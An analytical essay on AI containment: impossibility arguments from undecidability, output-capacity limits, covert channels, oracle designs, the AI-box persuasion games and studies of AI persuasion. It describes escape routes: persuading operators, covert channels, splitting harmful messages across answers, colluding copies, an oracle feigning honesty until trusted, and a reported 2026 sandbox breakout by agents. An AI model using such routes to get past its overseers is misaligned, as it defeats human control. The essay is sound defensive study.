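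The 2009 version of the proof assumed that the *compiler*, which translates C into machine instructions, made no mistakes, and that a small amount of hand-written low-level code was correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors, but the proof still assumes that the hardware works as described. If a memory chip changes a stored bit when it shouldn't, the theorem is still true, but it no longer describes the actual machine. The proofs about reading data also leave out timing, so one program might still learn something from how long another takes, which is a covert channel of the kind that worried Lampson. None of the proofs cover the operators or the many other programs that a working data centre needs. Undecidability has no bearing on how likely such assumptions are to fail, which has to be estimated.

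### Barriers that don't predict

A timer that cuts the power after an hour stops every program, including those that would otherwise run forever, and building one does not require solving the halting problem. No procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever try to send a message, but no program can succeed if the computer has no means of sending messages. The theorem concerns telling programs apart, which a barrier does not have to do because it can limit the effects of all programs in the same way.

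This is the most serious objection to the argument from undecidability, but defenders have some answers. One is that complete isolation gives up the benefits of having the system. Alfonseca and colleagues make this point about keeping a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Once operators want to use the system's output, they have to decide what to let through, and they seem to need prediction again.

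Whether the theorem applies depends on the kind of output the system is permitted to produce. If the output is a program that people will run with access to the outside world, deciding whether to release it is an instance of the harming problem, so the theorem applies to any checker that has to judge every such program correctly. If the output is a design for a water-treatment chemical, the operators need to understand the chemistry and perhaps how customers will store the product. That can be very hard to judge, but not because of the halting problem. If the output is a move in a board game, the operators can check it against a short list of legal moves and reject anything else.

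A defender can also say that the barrier is a physical object, and that a superintelligence might affect the world through some process the builders left out of their model. That would be a real failure, but it would come from a false belief about physics or engineering, so this argument no longer relies on computability theory.

### Gatekeepers for programs that an AI writes

Pérez-Acle (2026) examines the hardest of these cases, an AI whose output is code, in detail in the preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. In the paper's scenario, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. Each program must follow three simple rules: it must never perform a forbidden operation, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. The gatekeeper may read the code and run it for any length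 of time, but a machine must be able to check the evidence for each verdict in finite time.

A gatekeeper can confirm any violation of a "never" rule by running the program until the forbidden operation occurs, but no checking method can confirm compliance for every compliant program. For example, a program could search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture and perform the forbidden operation only if it finds one. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass every test that anyone could run in practice, but proving it safe would amount to proving the conjecture. Many other programs are easy to clear, such as those that contain no forbidden operation.

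The secrecy and response rules are harder to check, since no method can confirm every violation and none can confirm every case of compliance. Suppose a program publishes a number when the secret is 0 but has so far published nothing when the secret is 1. The second run may never publish anything, or it may just be slow. Likewise, a program that has answered a thousand requests may never answer the next one.

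Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given gatekeeper can't clear. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that gatekeeper's rules and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never clears an unsafe program can't clear this one, so the search never succeeds and the program never does anything forbidden. The program is about as long as the gatekeeper's checking code. If the gatekeeper refuses everything it can't clear, it blocks this harmless program and is somewhat less useful but no less secure.

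A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit and see what it does. But no method that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. Suppose the limit is T steps. One can write a program that runs the gatekeeper's checker on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden operation if the checker returns "permitted" and does nothing if it returns "forbidden". Any verdict that arrives well before the limit is wrong, so a checker that is always right must run for about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor.

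This makes it less reassuring that real computers are finite. A program with 300 bits of memory, less than a short text message, has 2^300 possible configurations, or about 2 × 10^90. If it hasn't broken the rule after that many steps, it has started repeating itself and will never break it, but nobody can wait that long. The result does favour sandboxes, however. In the worst case, running a program in isolation and blocking the forbidden operation if it occurs takes about as much computation as the best infallible check that could replace it.

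A sound partial list remains possible. The gatekeeper needs a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and it can ignore any other programs that might be safe. Pérez-Acle points out that working systems already do this. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe. With *proof-carrying code*, each program comes with its own proof, and the gatekeeper only has to check it. Gumbau Mezquita notes that an AGI required to supply such proofs couldn't take a legitimate action whose proof was too complex to be allowed.

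To see how often ordinary programs break the "never" rule, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% broke it. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the rule-breakers among the longest programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9%, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 or more steps missed none.

For the secrecy rule, by contrast, the test wrongly rejected a small share of the compliant programs no matter how long it ran, between 0.03% and 0.37% depending on program length. Pérez-Acle found that all the compliant programs the longest tests rejected published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

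These error rates describe random strings of instructions, and Pérez-Acle warns against applying them to deployed AI agents. Random programs seldom delay a violation for long because nothing selects them for doing so. An AI trying to get past a known time-limited test might produce exactly the rare programs that do, and the average error rate would then not predict how often the test fails. The simulations are therefore evidence against the idea that undecidability makes all software checks futile, but only weak evidence that such checks would stop a hostile superintelligence. A gatekeeper facing one would do better to rely on the partial list, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the programs arise.

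### Machines that are built to halt

Another response, proposed by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, is to build AI systems that always stop after a finite number of steps. Many neural networks already do, because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers. If the input is at most L bits long, someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every output, although this would take far too long for realistic values of L.

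Melo and colleagues prefer a filter, in which a *judge function* examines each output after the AI has produced it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless default answer. This works for any AI that is certain to halt, and it doesn't require predicting what the AI will do. The filter restricts what the AI may output, and it is only as good as the judge. They say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, which would certainly be true of a judge that had to recognise a subtly defective chemical.

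The guarantee is also easy to lose. A language model limited to a set number of words always halts, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly until it finishes a task may not. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the whole process. They add that halting makes alignment checkable in principle, but does not make the system aligned or the check practical.

Their title still slightly overstates what halting alone achieves. Suppose a program takes an even number greater than 2, checks whether it is the sum of two primes, and prints a forbidden word if it isn't. The program halts on every input, but proving that it never prints the word would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. The limit on input length is therefore as important as the guarantee of halting, and a lab can impose both.

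Gumbau Mezquita objects that although one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems, and a self-modifying AGI might turn into any of them. Even checking one system can require an infeasible amount of computation. Chess has finitely many positions, about 10^44 by Gumbau Mezquita's figure, but no computer could go through them all. The point about computation is sound, but it supports only the claim that containment is difficult. The other part of the objection assumes that the AI can rewrite itself without restriction, which a lab trying to contain it has good reason to forbid.

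### Broader impossibility claims

Several recent papers extend the argument from containment to alignment or to AI safety as a whole. Most follow a pattern set by *On Controllability of AI*, in which Yampolskiy deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that "impossible" can mean either that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules something out or that the speaker sees no way to do it. Yampolskiy aims for a proof, so assessing his argument requires examining its stated axioms.

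| Paper | Main claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbau Mezquita | No algorithm can certify that an AGI will stay safe as it changes itself | The AGI can run any program and modify itself without restriction |
| Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues | Misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI | General AI must be able to carry out any computation, and so inherits undecidability |
| Vassilev | No set of guardrails is complete | The guardrails work by proving statements about prompts |
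| Yao | Verifying the safety of highly capable AI is intractable | Safety means no catastrophe on any possible input, with a tolerated error that shrinks towards zero |

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a system into the next. He proves that if a rule turns some safe versions into unsafe ones and meets a few technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every version whether the next step will preserve its safety status. He concludes that only narrow AI can have a permanent certificate. But this conclusion is partly true by definition, because he counts a system that has stopped changing as no longer general. A human-level model that never altered its own code would still be an AGI in the usual sense. He accepts that the theorem may not apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of changes, and he treats boxing as one of several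 ways to trade generality for safety.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) concludes that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable and proposes, as a remedy, a variety of competing AI agents that keep one another in check. Undecidability alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An AI could be aligned even though no general procedure identifies every aligned AI, just as the program that Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can't clear is nonetheless safe.

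Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to *guardrails*, the filters that block unacceptable requests to a chatbot. He proves that for any checker there is a true statement about some unacceptable prompt that the checker can't verify, and infers that some unacceptable prompts will get past any policy. But the unverifiable statement is that every algorithm that outputs the prompt is longer than a certain length. A filter can block the prompt without verifying this statement. For example, a filter that rejects every request blocks every unacceptable prompt. The inference therefore fails, although a more useful filter may well miss some prompts for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

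*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) assumes that a system counts as safe only with proof that it won't cause a catastrophe on any possible input, and that society's tolerance for error falls towards zero as the system becomes more capable. Yao argues that verification is then *coNP-complete*, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yao presents this as one of five "pillars of impossibility", but coNP-complete problems are decidable, which means that computers can solve them given enough time. The worst-case standard also assumes that any input may reach the system and that its outputs can cause a catastrophe, but a container gives its operators some control over both.

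## The argument that any useful output is a leak

The argument from undecidability depends on a theorem about programs. A shorter argument for impossibility depends only on what it means to use something. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers developers who build an AI inside a virtual world, a simulated environment on a computer, so that they can study it before giving it access to the real one. Ideally, nothing could leak out of the virtual world. He concludes that such a "leakproof" arrangement is "impossible, or at least pointless". Step by step, his reasoning is:

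1. An AI system is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them.
2. For that, they must at least be able to observe it.
3. When they observe it, some information passes from its world into theirs and affects them.
4. In a leakproof setup, no information gets out.
5. So no leakproof setup is useful.

People can look at an output without learning anything from it, but step 3 still holds for useful output because they have to learn something from an output to use it. Suppose a lab asks an AI which of two vaccine candidates, A or B, works better. Reading the answer on the screen is useful only if the answer depends on what the AI worked out, and in that case reading it takes information out of the setup.

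The steps better support the conclusion that secure containment is pointless than that it is impossible. The vault a mile underground, where the computer melts before anyone sees its output, lets no information out, and the argument doesn't show otherwise. The argument only rules out a setup that is useful and leaks nothing, and it does so for any system, regardless of its intelligence. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator in a sealed room leaks information when someone reads its display.

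Ordinary security software has the same problem. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, 2013) gives the example of a login program, which leaks something about the correct password whenever it rejects a wrong one. With a four-digit PIN, a rejection eliminates one of 10,000 possibilities, which leaks about 0.00014 bits. (A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) A login program that leaked nothing would have to ignore what the user typed, so banks accept the leak and limit the number of guesses.

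### What else an escape requires

Information can leave without the system leaving, just as a prisoner's letters leave the prison while the prisoner stays inside. A letter could also help arrange an escape, but only if somebody outside is able and willing to act on it.

Chalmers adds further premises to get from a leak to an escape. The developers will presumably have some way to give the AI more access, such as connecting it to the internet. An AI that knows about the developers and can communicate with them will find something to say that persuades them to do so. The AI also has to want to leave. These claims concern engineering, human psychology and the AI's goals, and none of them follows from the fact that observation transmits information. So while he considers a useful setup that leaks nothing a contradiction, he says only that confining a superintelligence to a virtual world is "almost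 certainly impossible", which is an estimate of how likely it is to get out.

He doesn't think that refusing to talk to a superintelligence would be enough. If it had read human texts, it could model its observers and behave in ways that led them to release it. Developers who wanted a leakproof world would therefore also have to keep information about people from getting in, including any quirks of the simulation that hint at a designer. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so their developers have already given up this precaution.

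Still, Chalmers recommends imperfect containment for early systems. If developers avoid communicating with an AI and build no exit into its virtual world, he thinks they can reasonably expect to observe it, at least at first, without giving it control over our world. He considers this almost certainly safer than giving the AI a body. If the initial period went well, developers could allow limited communication and later more.

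Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers added that the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed simulations. He imagined superintelligent beings who leave millions of simulated universes running and collect statistics at the end, with little danger to themselves. But collecting statistics is still a kind of observation, so by his original argument those simulations leak too. He seems to assume that a small leak is much less dangerous than a large one, and if so, the size of the leak is worth calculating.

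### Lampson's bill

Lampson had already treated leaks as something to limit. In his example, a program handles a customer's data, and the program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill. The program could encode some of the data in the amount it charges. For example, if it can choose any amount from £100.00 to £100.99, the bill can carry one of 100 messages, or about 6.6 bits, and the customer sees only a plausible price. Lampson thought restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

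The leak to the owner falls to zero if the customer works out the bill from published prices and the owner can only accept or refuse it, as with a company's purchase order, so that the program has no influence over the amount. The program is still useful because the customer reads its results. Chalmers's argument is about the customer, since whoever uses the system has to receive something from it.

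Lampson called the bill a *legitimate* channel because it is meant to carry information, though not the customer's secrets. His example of a covert channel is the program's effect on the speed of the rest of the computer, which another program could observe. Random disturbances don't close such a channel, because as long as the program has any effect on speed, information can get through reliably, though perhaps very slowly. To block it, the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate pointless activity that hides the effect, which can waste a lot of computing time. Lampson's less wasteful alternative was to limit the channel's *capacity*, which is the most information it can carry in a given time.

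A limit on a channel's capacity is reassuring only if there is also a limit on how long the channel stays open. A channel that carries a thousandth of a bit per second carries about 86 bits in a day and more than 31,000 in a year, enough for a page or two of text.

### Counting the possible messages

When the output is narrow enough, operators can put a number on the risk. An answer of *k* bits selects one of 2^k messages: two for a yes or no, 1,024 for ten bits, and about a billion for thirty. Suppose the operators list every permitted message before they switch the system on, and that each message, as far as they can tell, has a probability *e* of being dangerous to receive. The chance that at least one of several things is true is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so:

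P(at least one message is dangerous) ≤ 2^k × e

This holds whatever the AI's goals are, because it counts the whole list as unsafe if even one message on it is dangerous. If none is, the AI can't do harm by choosing among them, however intelligent it is. With *e* at one in a million, the results are:

| Bits | Possible messages | Upper limit on the chance of danger | Chance if each message is an independent risk |
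|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | None | 65% |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | None | Almost 100% |

For 20 bits or more, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so it sets no limit. Danger may still be unlikely. If the messages are either all safe or all dangerous, perhaps because their safety depends on whether one door is locked, the chance of danger stays at one in a million however long the list is. But operators who don't know how the risks are related can't rely on this. To get the limit for 30 bits back down to 0.1%, they would need *e* to be about one in a trillion.

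Thirty bits is roughly four typed characters, so this method can't certify even a sentence of free text. But a permitted message can be long if people write it beforehand, because choosing one of 1,024 finished reports conveys only ten bits.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- People wrote the list. If the AI wrote the 1,024 reports, it made far more than ten bits' worth of choices in writing them.
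- The probability *e* covers everything that people will do after receiving the message. "Yes" may be a harmless answer to one question and a deadly answer to "Is this water safe to drink?"
- Nothing else gets out. If the AI can also choose among a thousand distinguishable times at which to answer, there are about a million combinations of answer and time, and the limit rises from 0.1% to over 100%. Refusing to answer counts as a message too.
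- The AI answers only once.

The value of *e* is a judgement. One in a million might be defensible for a list of legal chess moves, but hardly for a list of new chemicals that people intend to make.

### Many short answers

Operators can easily violate the assumption of a single answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe operators who are confident that any five-bit message is safe but need a ten-bit answer to their question. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. The operators trust all 32 possible messages for each half, but that confidence doesn't extend to the 1,024 possible combinations. If nobody can verify the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend verifying each part, and settling that oracle's reward, before asking for the next.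 A single oracle should likewise maximize only the reward for its current answer, or it might spread a dangerous message over several answers.

An argument from online discussions extends this to an oracle that can only answer yes or no. Any text or program can be written as a string of ones and zeros, so people could extract one from the oracle by asking whether each digit is a 1. A patient superintelligence could answer honestly until people trusted it, then work a harmful plan into its later answers and lead them to carry it out. If so, restricting the oracle to yes or no adds no lasting safety.

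The argument's arithmetic is right. Thirty yes-or-no answers can form about a billion sequences, which is already too many for the formula above. A limit on each answer therefore does little without a limit on the total output.

But an oracle that can send a plan can't necessarily get people to carry it out. That depends partly on who decides what the answers mean. If people ask for a program one digit at a time and then run it, they defeat their own restriction. If they ask whether each of thirty rock samples contains gold, the answers also form a string of digits, but nobody will run it as a program. The oracle can then do harm only through what people do when they believe its answers. It might still ruin a mining company with well-chosen lies, but it would have to predict how people would react to a whole series of answers. Assuming it can do that goes much further than assuming it can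 send a long string.

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) describes a scheme meant to get a long message out of hostile AIs without letting them choose it. Operators want a proof of some theorem. An AI submits its proof to an automatic filter, which tells the operators only whether it received a valid one, and always after the same delay. The operators ask for a proof one digit long, then two digits, and so on, using a new AI each time. Once they know the shortest length, they ask whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0, and continue digit by digit. If every AI submits a proof whenever it can, the operators end up with the shortest proof the AIs can find, or the first in dictionary order if there are several. The proof may be millions of digits long, but the AIs did not choose it.

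The filter prevents an AI from passing off a wrong "yes" as proven, but the AI can still make the operators conclude "no" wrongly by withholding its proof. To deter this, Christiano relied on the threat of destroying any AI that failed to produce a proof. Commenters objected that the AIs might coordinate without contact, by predicting one another's decisions, and withhold harmless proofs so that the operators received a harmful one. Christiano later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

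A cap on the total number of answers limits the risk regardless of the AIs' incentives. Suppose that people only ever get ten yes-or-no answers in total from a system and all its copies, and that each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. However well the copies coordinate, the chance that there is a dangerous sequence for them to choose is at most about 0.1%. But ten answers may be too few to justify building the system.

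### When one bit does most of the harm

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that limiting how much information a program can leak need not limit the harm. He returns to Lampson's example but makes the program and its owner *strategic*, meaning that each can reason about what to send and how the other will interpret it. Suppose the customer's file contains a million bits. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part, so a leak of one bit would probably be harmless. A strategic program could use that bit to report whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The program and its owner may not even need to agree beforehand on what the bit means, if both know that this is the most damaging fact in the file and each expects the other to think of it.

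Schroeder de Witt grants that this is, in one sense, ordinary data compression, which information theory has always allowed for. He is concerned that the sender chooses what to preserve by how much damage it will do, so the customer can suffer most of the possible harm even when the limit on the number of bits holds.

In his view, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

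- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is less than the *entropy* of the most harmful fact available to them, which is the average number of bits it takes to report that fact.

An AGI could hardly do most intellectual work without being strategic. It is also hard to be sure that two AI systems have too little in common if both learned from the same books and websites. Containment therefore usually has to rely on limiting capacity, and how strict the limit must be depends on how many bits the harm requires. An AI whose program fills a terabyte would need about 22 million years to copy itself out at 1,000 bits a day. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary limits work when the harm depends on many bits. But if the secret is whether a patient has a disease that affects one person in a thousand,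 its entropy is only about 0.011 bits, and the remaining capacity would have to be even smaller.

Even that condition looks slightly too weak. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be true or false, so its entropy is one bit, and a channel reports it correctly 98.7% of the time. The errors reduce the channel's capacity to 0.9 bits, below the entropy, yet the receiver is almost certain of the fact. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt writes that the channel should carry almost no information about the fact, which is a safer standard.

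### Information leaked and harm done

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers already knew that the amount of information leaked need not match the harm done. In *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (2012), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues measured a leak by its value to an adversary, who might benefit from guessing the whole secret or just one property of it. Their method compares what the adversary can expect to gain before and after seeing the output. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) explains that the largest possible ratio between the two, across all adversaries and all prior beliefs, depends only on the channel.

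Seeing a *k*-bit answer can multiply an adversary's expected gain by at most 2^k, because an adversary who can't see it could guess at random and be right one time in 2^k. One bit can therefore at most double the expected gain.

The same doubling can be trivial or enormous. A thief who has one guess at the four-digit PIN of an account containing £1,000 can expect to gain 10p, and learning whether the PIN is odd or even raises this to 20p. A speculator who will make £100 million by correctly guessing whether a company is about to fail, and who thinks both outcomes equally likely, can expect £50 million, and learning the answer, which is also one bit, raises this to £100 million.

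The limit on the ratio also assumes that the adversary loses nothing by guessing wrong. Suppose a blackmailer would gain £10,000 by threatening someone who has the rare disease but lose £100 by threatening anyone else. Threatening people at random would lose an average of about £90 per threat, so the blackmailer threatens no one and gains nothing. One accurate bit about each person makes the crime profitable, and no ratio can describe an increase from zero.

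The formula 2^k × *e* still holds in these cases, but a small *e* is harder to justify. If the AI knows a ruinous secret and an accomplice is waiting to hear it, the danger from a "yes" is greater than one in a million. Operators can reduce that danger, without narrowing the output, by keeping secrets out of the setup and restricting what people and other systems can do in response to an answer. Schroeder de Witt similarly wants security arguments to cover which harmful actions remain possible given the communication that is left.

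He doubts that anyone can solve the problem completely for systems of capable AI agents. He also expects better monitoring to help less than one might hope, because it mainly improves control over information, while more capable agents are better at turning a small signal into coordinated action. His argument is conceptual and applies most directly when the receiver is also an AI agent or an accomplice. If the only receiver is an operator who doesn't want to help the AI, limiting the output to a few bits still gives real protection, as long as a wrong answer wouldn't itself be disastrous.

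## The argument that a smarter system will always get out

A cap on output does nothing about ways out that nobody has thought of, such as an unknown flaw in a chip. Much informal pessimism about containment starts there. The argument is roughly:

1. A superintelligence can find ways of acting that no person would think of.
2. The people who build a setup can close only the ways out that they think of.
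3. So every setup still has some way out.
4. A superintelligence inside the setup will find that way out and use it.

If this argument held for every setup and every superintelligence, it would establish the threshold claim that every AI above some level of capability escapes every setup.

### What each premise establishes

Step 1 is hard to dispute. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that professional commentators thought was a mistake, and it went on to win the game. But the move was legal, and everyone could see the board. A system that can surprise people may still be unable to escape, because there may be no way out.

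Step 2 is false as it stands. A builder who removes the network hardware stops every attack over the network, including those nobody has invented yet. But builders do have to foresee the *kinds* of path an attack could take, and people have often missed some. Security researchers have made computers without wireless hardware send data by radio, using the faint signals that ordinary components give off. A builder who had thought only about cables would have left that path open. So a weaker version of step 2 is true, and it is a good reason to doubt any particular setup.

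Even the weaker version doesn't imply step 3. The builders may have missed nothing that matters, or a barrier against a path they knew about may also block one they didn't. Step 3 is a generalisation from experience. Nearly every complex computer system that experts have attacked for long enough has turned out to have flaws. That is strong evidence that a data centre running millions of lines of code has flaws, but much weaker evidence that a mechanical timer that cuts the power does.

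Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because the AI also has to find the flaw and reach it in time. People in security often point out that an attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to fix them all. But unlike most hackers, a contained AI may not get a second try, because a failed attempt could alert its operators. Still, step 4 isn't far-fetched, since the agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 found a previously unknown flaw without being superintelligent.

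The argument therefore gives good grounds for distrusting a complex setup with a superintelligence inside. It doesn't justify the word "always".

### Chess, from equal and unequal positions

An amateur playing a top chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. This is a fair reply to anyone who refuses to worry about escape until somebody describes the exact plan, because people would already have blocked any plan they could describe.

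The prediction that a stronger chess program will win assumes that the game starts from an equal position. A program that starts with only a king can't win however far ahead it calculates, because a lone king can't give checkmate. The builders of a containment setup choose the AI's starting position, and they have no reason to make it fair.

The weaker side may need a bigger advantage than it expects, though. A version of the chess program Leela Chess Zero trained to play without a queen beats many club players in fast games. Chess also has complete, published rules, whereas the builders of a containment setup have only an approximate description of how their hardware behaves, so an AI might use an effect that the chip's manual doesn't mention. Anyone who uses the chess analogy, on either side of the debate, has to explain why a real setup resembles an equal position or one in which the stronger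 player has only a king.

### The AI-box experiments

Designers understand the operators less well than any other part of a containment setup. Chalmers concluded that confining a superintelligence is almost certainly impossible, partly because it could persuade its operators to release it. Yudkowsky had made the same point about persuasion for years, and people kept answering that they could just say no. In 2002 he offered to test this with a game in which he would play an AI in a box and the doubter would play a *gatekeeper* with the power to release it. They would type to each other for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 for not releasing the AI.

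Yudkowsky wrote down detailed rules after the first two games. The person playing the AI may lie and manipulate but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, even by being illogical or dropping out of character, but has to keep talking. Only a deliberate release counts, so the AI doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words or by getting him to accept the blueprint of a dangerous machine. If the gatekeeper tests the AI or inspects its code within the story, the person playing the AI decides what he finds. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

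In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky reports that he won both early games, the second with $20 at stake. People then offered him thousands of dollars to play. He won the first of three such games, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. His only hint about his method is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

Justin Corwin ran a longer series of 26 games. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's subjects had approached Yudkowsky. The entry reports that both won many but not all of their games, and gives no count of Corwin's wins.

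Later players have published more detail about their games, but not about the conversations. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes winning once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, after an earlier loss. Tuxedage still calls wins for the AI "a statistical anomaly" and thinks gatekeepers should win by default. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who let Tuxedage out, was unsure about the decision at first and disowned it after more thought. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes starting out certain of winning, then releasing the AI after well over two hours. The opponent was a housemate who knew Datawitch well, and no money was at stake.

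If the reports are honest, these games show that text alone can persuade someone who had resolved to say no. The result is more worrying because a human played the AI. Yudkowsky adds that people who can't think of an argument that would persuade them haven't shown that none exists. He is right, but by the same reasoning, people who can't think of a setup that would hold haven't shown that containment is impossible.

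These games can't show how often gatekeepers in general would let the AI out. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But they were volunteers interested in AI, and none was a trained operator. People who win easily as gatekeepers may also not bother to write about it, as one such winner suggested in a comment on Datawitch's post.

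Secrecy further weakens the evidence. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private so that people wouldn't read one and decide that they wouldn't have fallen for it. But another commenter on the same post pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper was really persuaded or agreed to pretend, perhaps to make people take AI safety more seriously. For Tuxedage's win, one person read the logs and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

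The game also doesn't closely resemble the job of guarding a real AI. Gatekeepers know that releasing Yudkowsky will hurt nobody, which makes it easier to give in. Datawitch replies that gatekeepers only have to hold out for one evening, while an operator would face the AI every working day. Both differences are real, and nobody knows how large either is. The rule that gives the gatekeeper sole authority to open the box clearly favours the AI. Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI has to convince a committee, but said he didn't have time to play it.

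### What AI systems can already do

There is now much better evidence about AI persuasion, though it comes from an easier task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

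| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
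| AI | An instruction to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more. The accuracy of those claims made little difference, and participants could hardly tell which were false.

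In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p over the control group's, while the AI increased it by 21.3p. So the AI's advantage extends to behaviour, at least when very little money is at stake.

Unlike an operator who expects manipulation, the participants had no reason to resist, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a machine. Moving 13 points on a policy question is a much smaller step than breaking a rule one was hired to keep. People may also get used to an AI's style. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, quotes a study whose participants became "progressively less persuaded" by an AI as the experiment went on.

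Two of the findings still matter for operators. Limiting the AI to short, slow messages removes most of its advantage over a skilled human, although the coached debaters it then matched were quite persuasive. The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again months later. That is reassuring about elections but much less so about containment. An operator only has to be persuaded for as long as it takes to open a connection, and SoundLogic also changed position after the release.

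Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who finds the study encouraging about how reasonable people are. He argues that if the AI persuades with facts, what it can persuade people of depends on what it can reasonably claim. This is less reassuring given the finding that false claims worked about as well as true ones. An operator may also be unable to independently check what a contained system reports about its own experiments.

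All of these systems fall short of superintelligence, so the study gives a rough minimum for what a superintelligence could do with willing listeners. It doesn't show that every operator could be talked into letting a system out.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, researchers at the American think tank RAND, put the opposing case in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* (2025). They object to a picture of superintelligence as "all but omnipotent", which they find in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote. They argue that computation, information theory and physics constrain any intelligence, so engineers could build safeguards on those constraints. They offer this as a hypothesis and accept that perfect containment may never exist. They hope for security that makes an attack take the AI more time and computing power, and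 makes people more likely to notice it.

Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. Each time Vermeer and Heitzenrater suppose that AIvan is more capable, they strengthen the defence:

- If AIvan can find keys stored on a computer, Alice and Bob keep the keys offline.
- They add metal shielding to block stray signals.
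- They adopt *post-quantum* encryption, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers.
- Finally, in case AIvan can do even better, perhaps by inventing new physics, they use a *one-time pad*.

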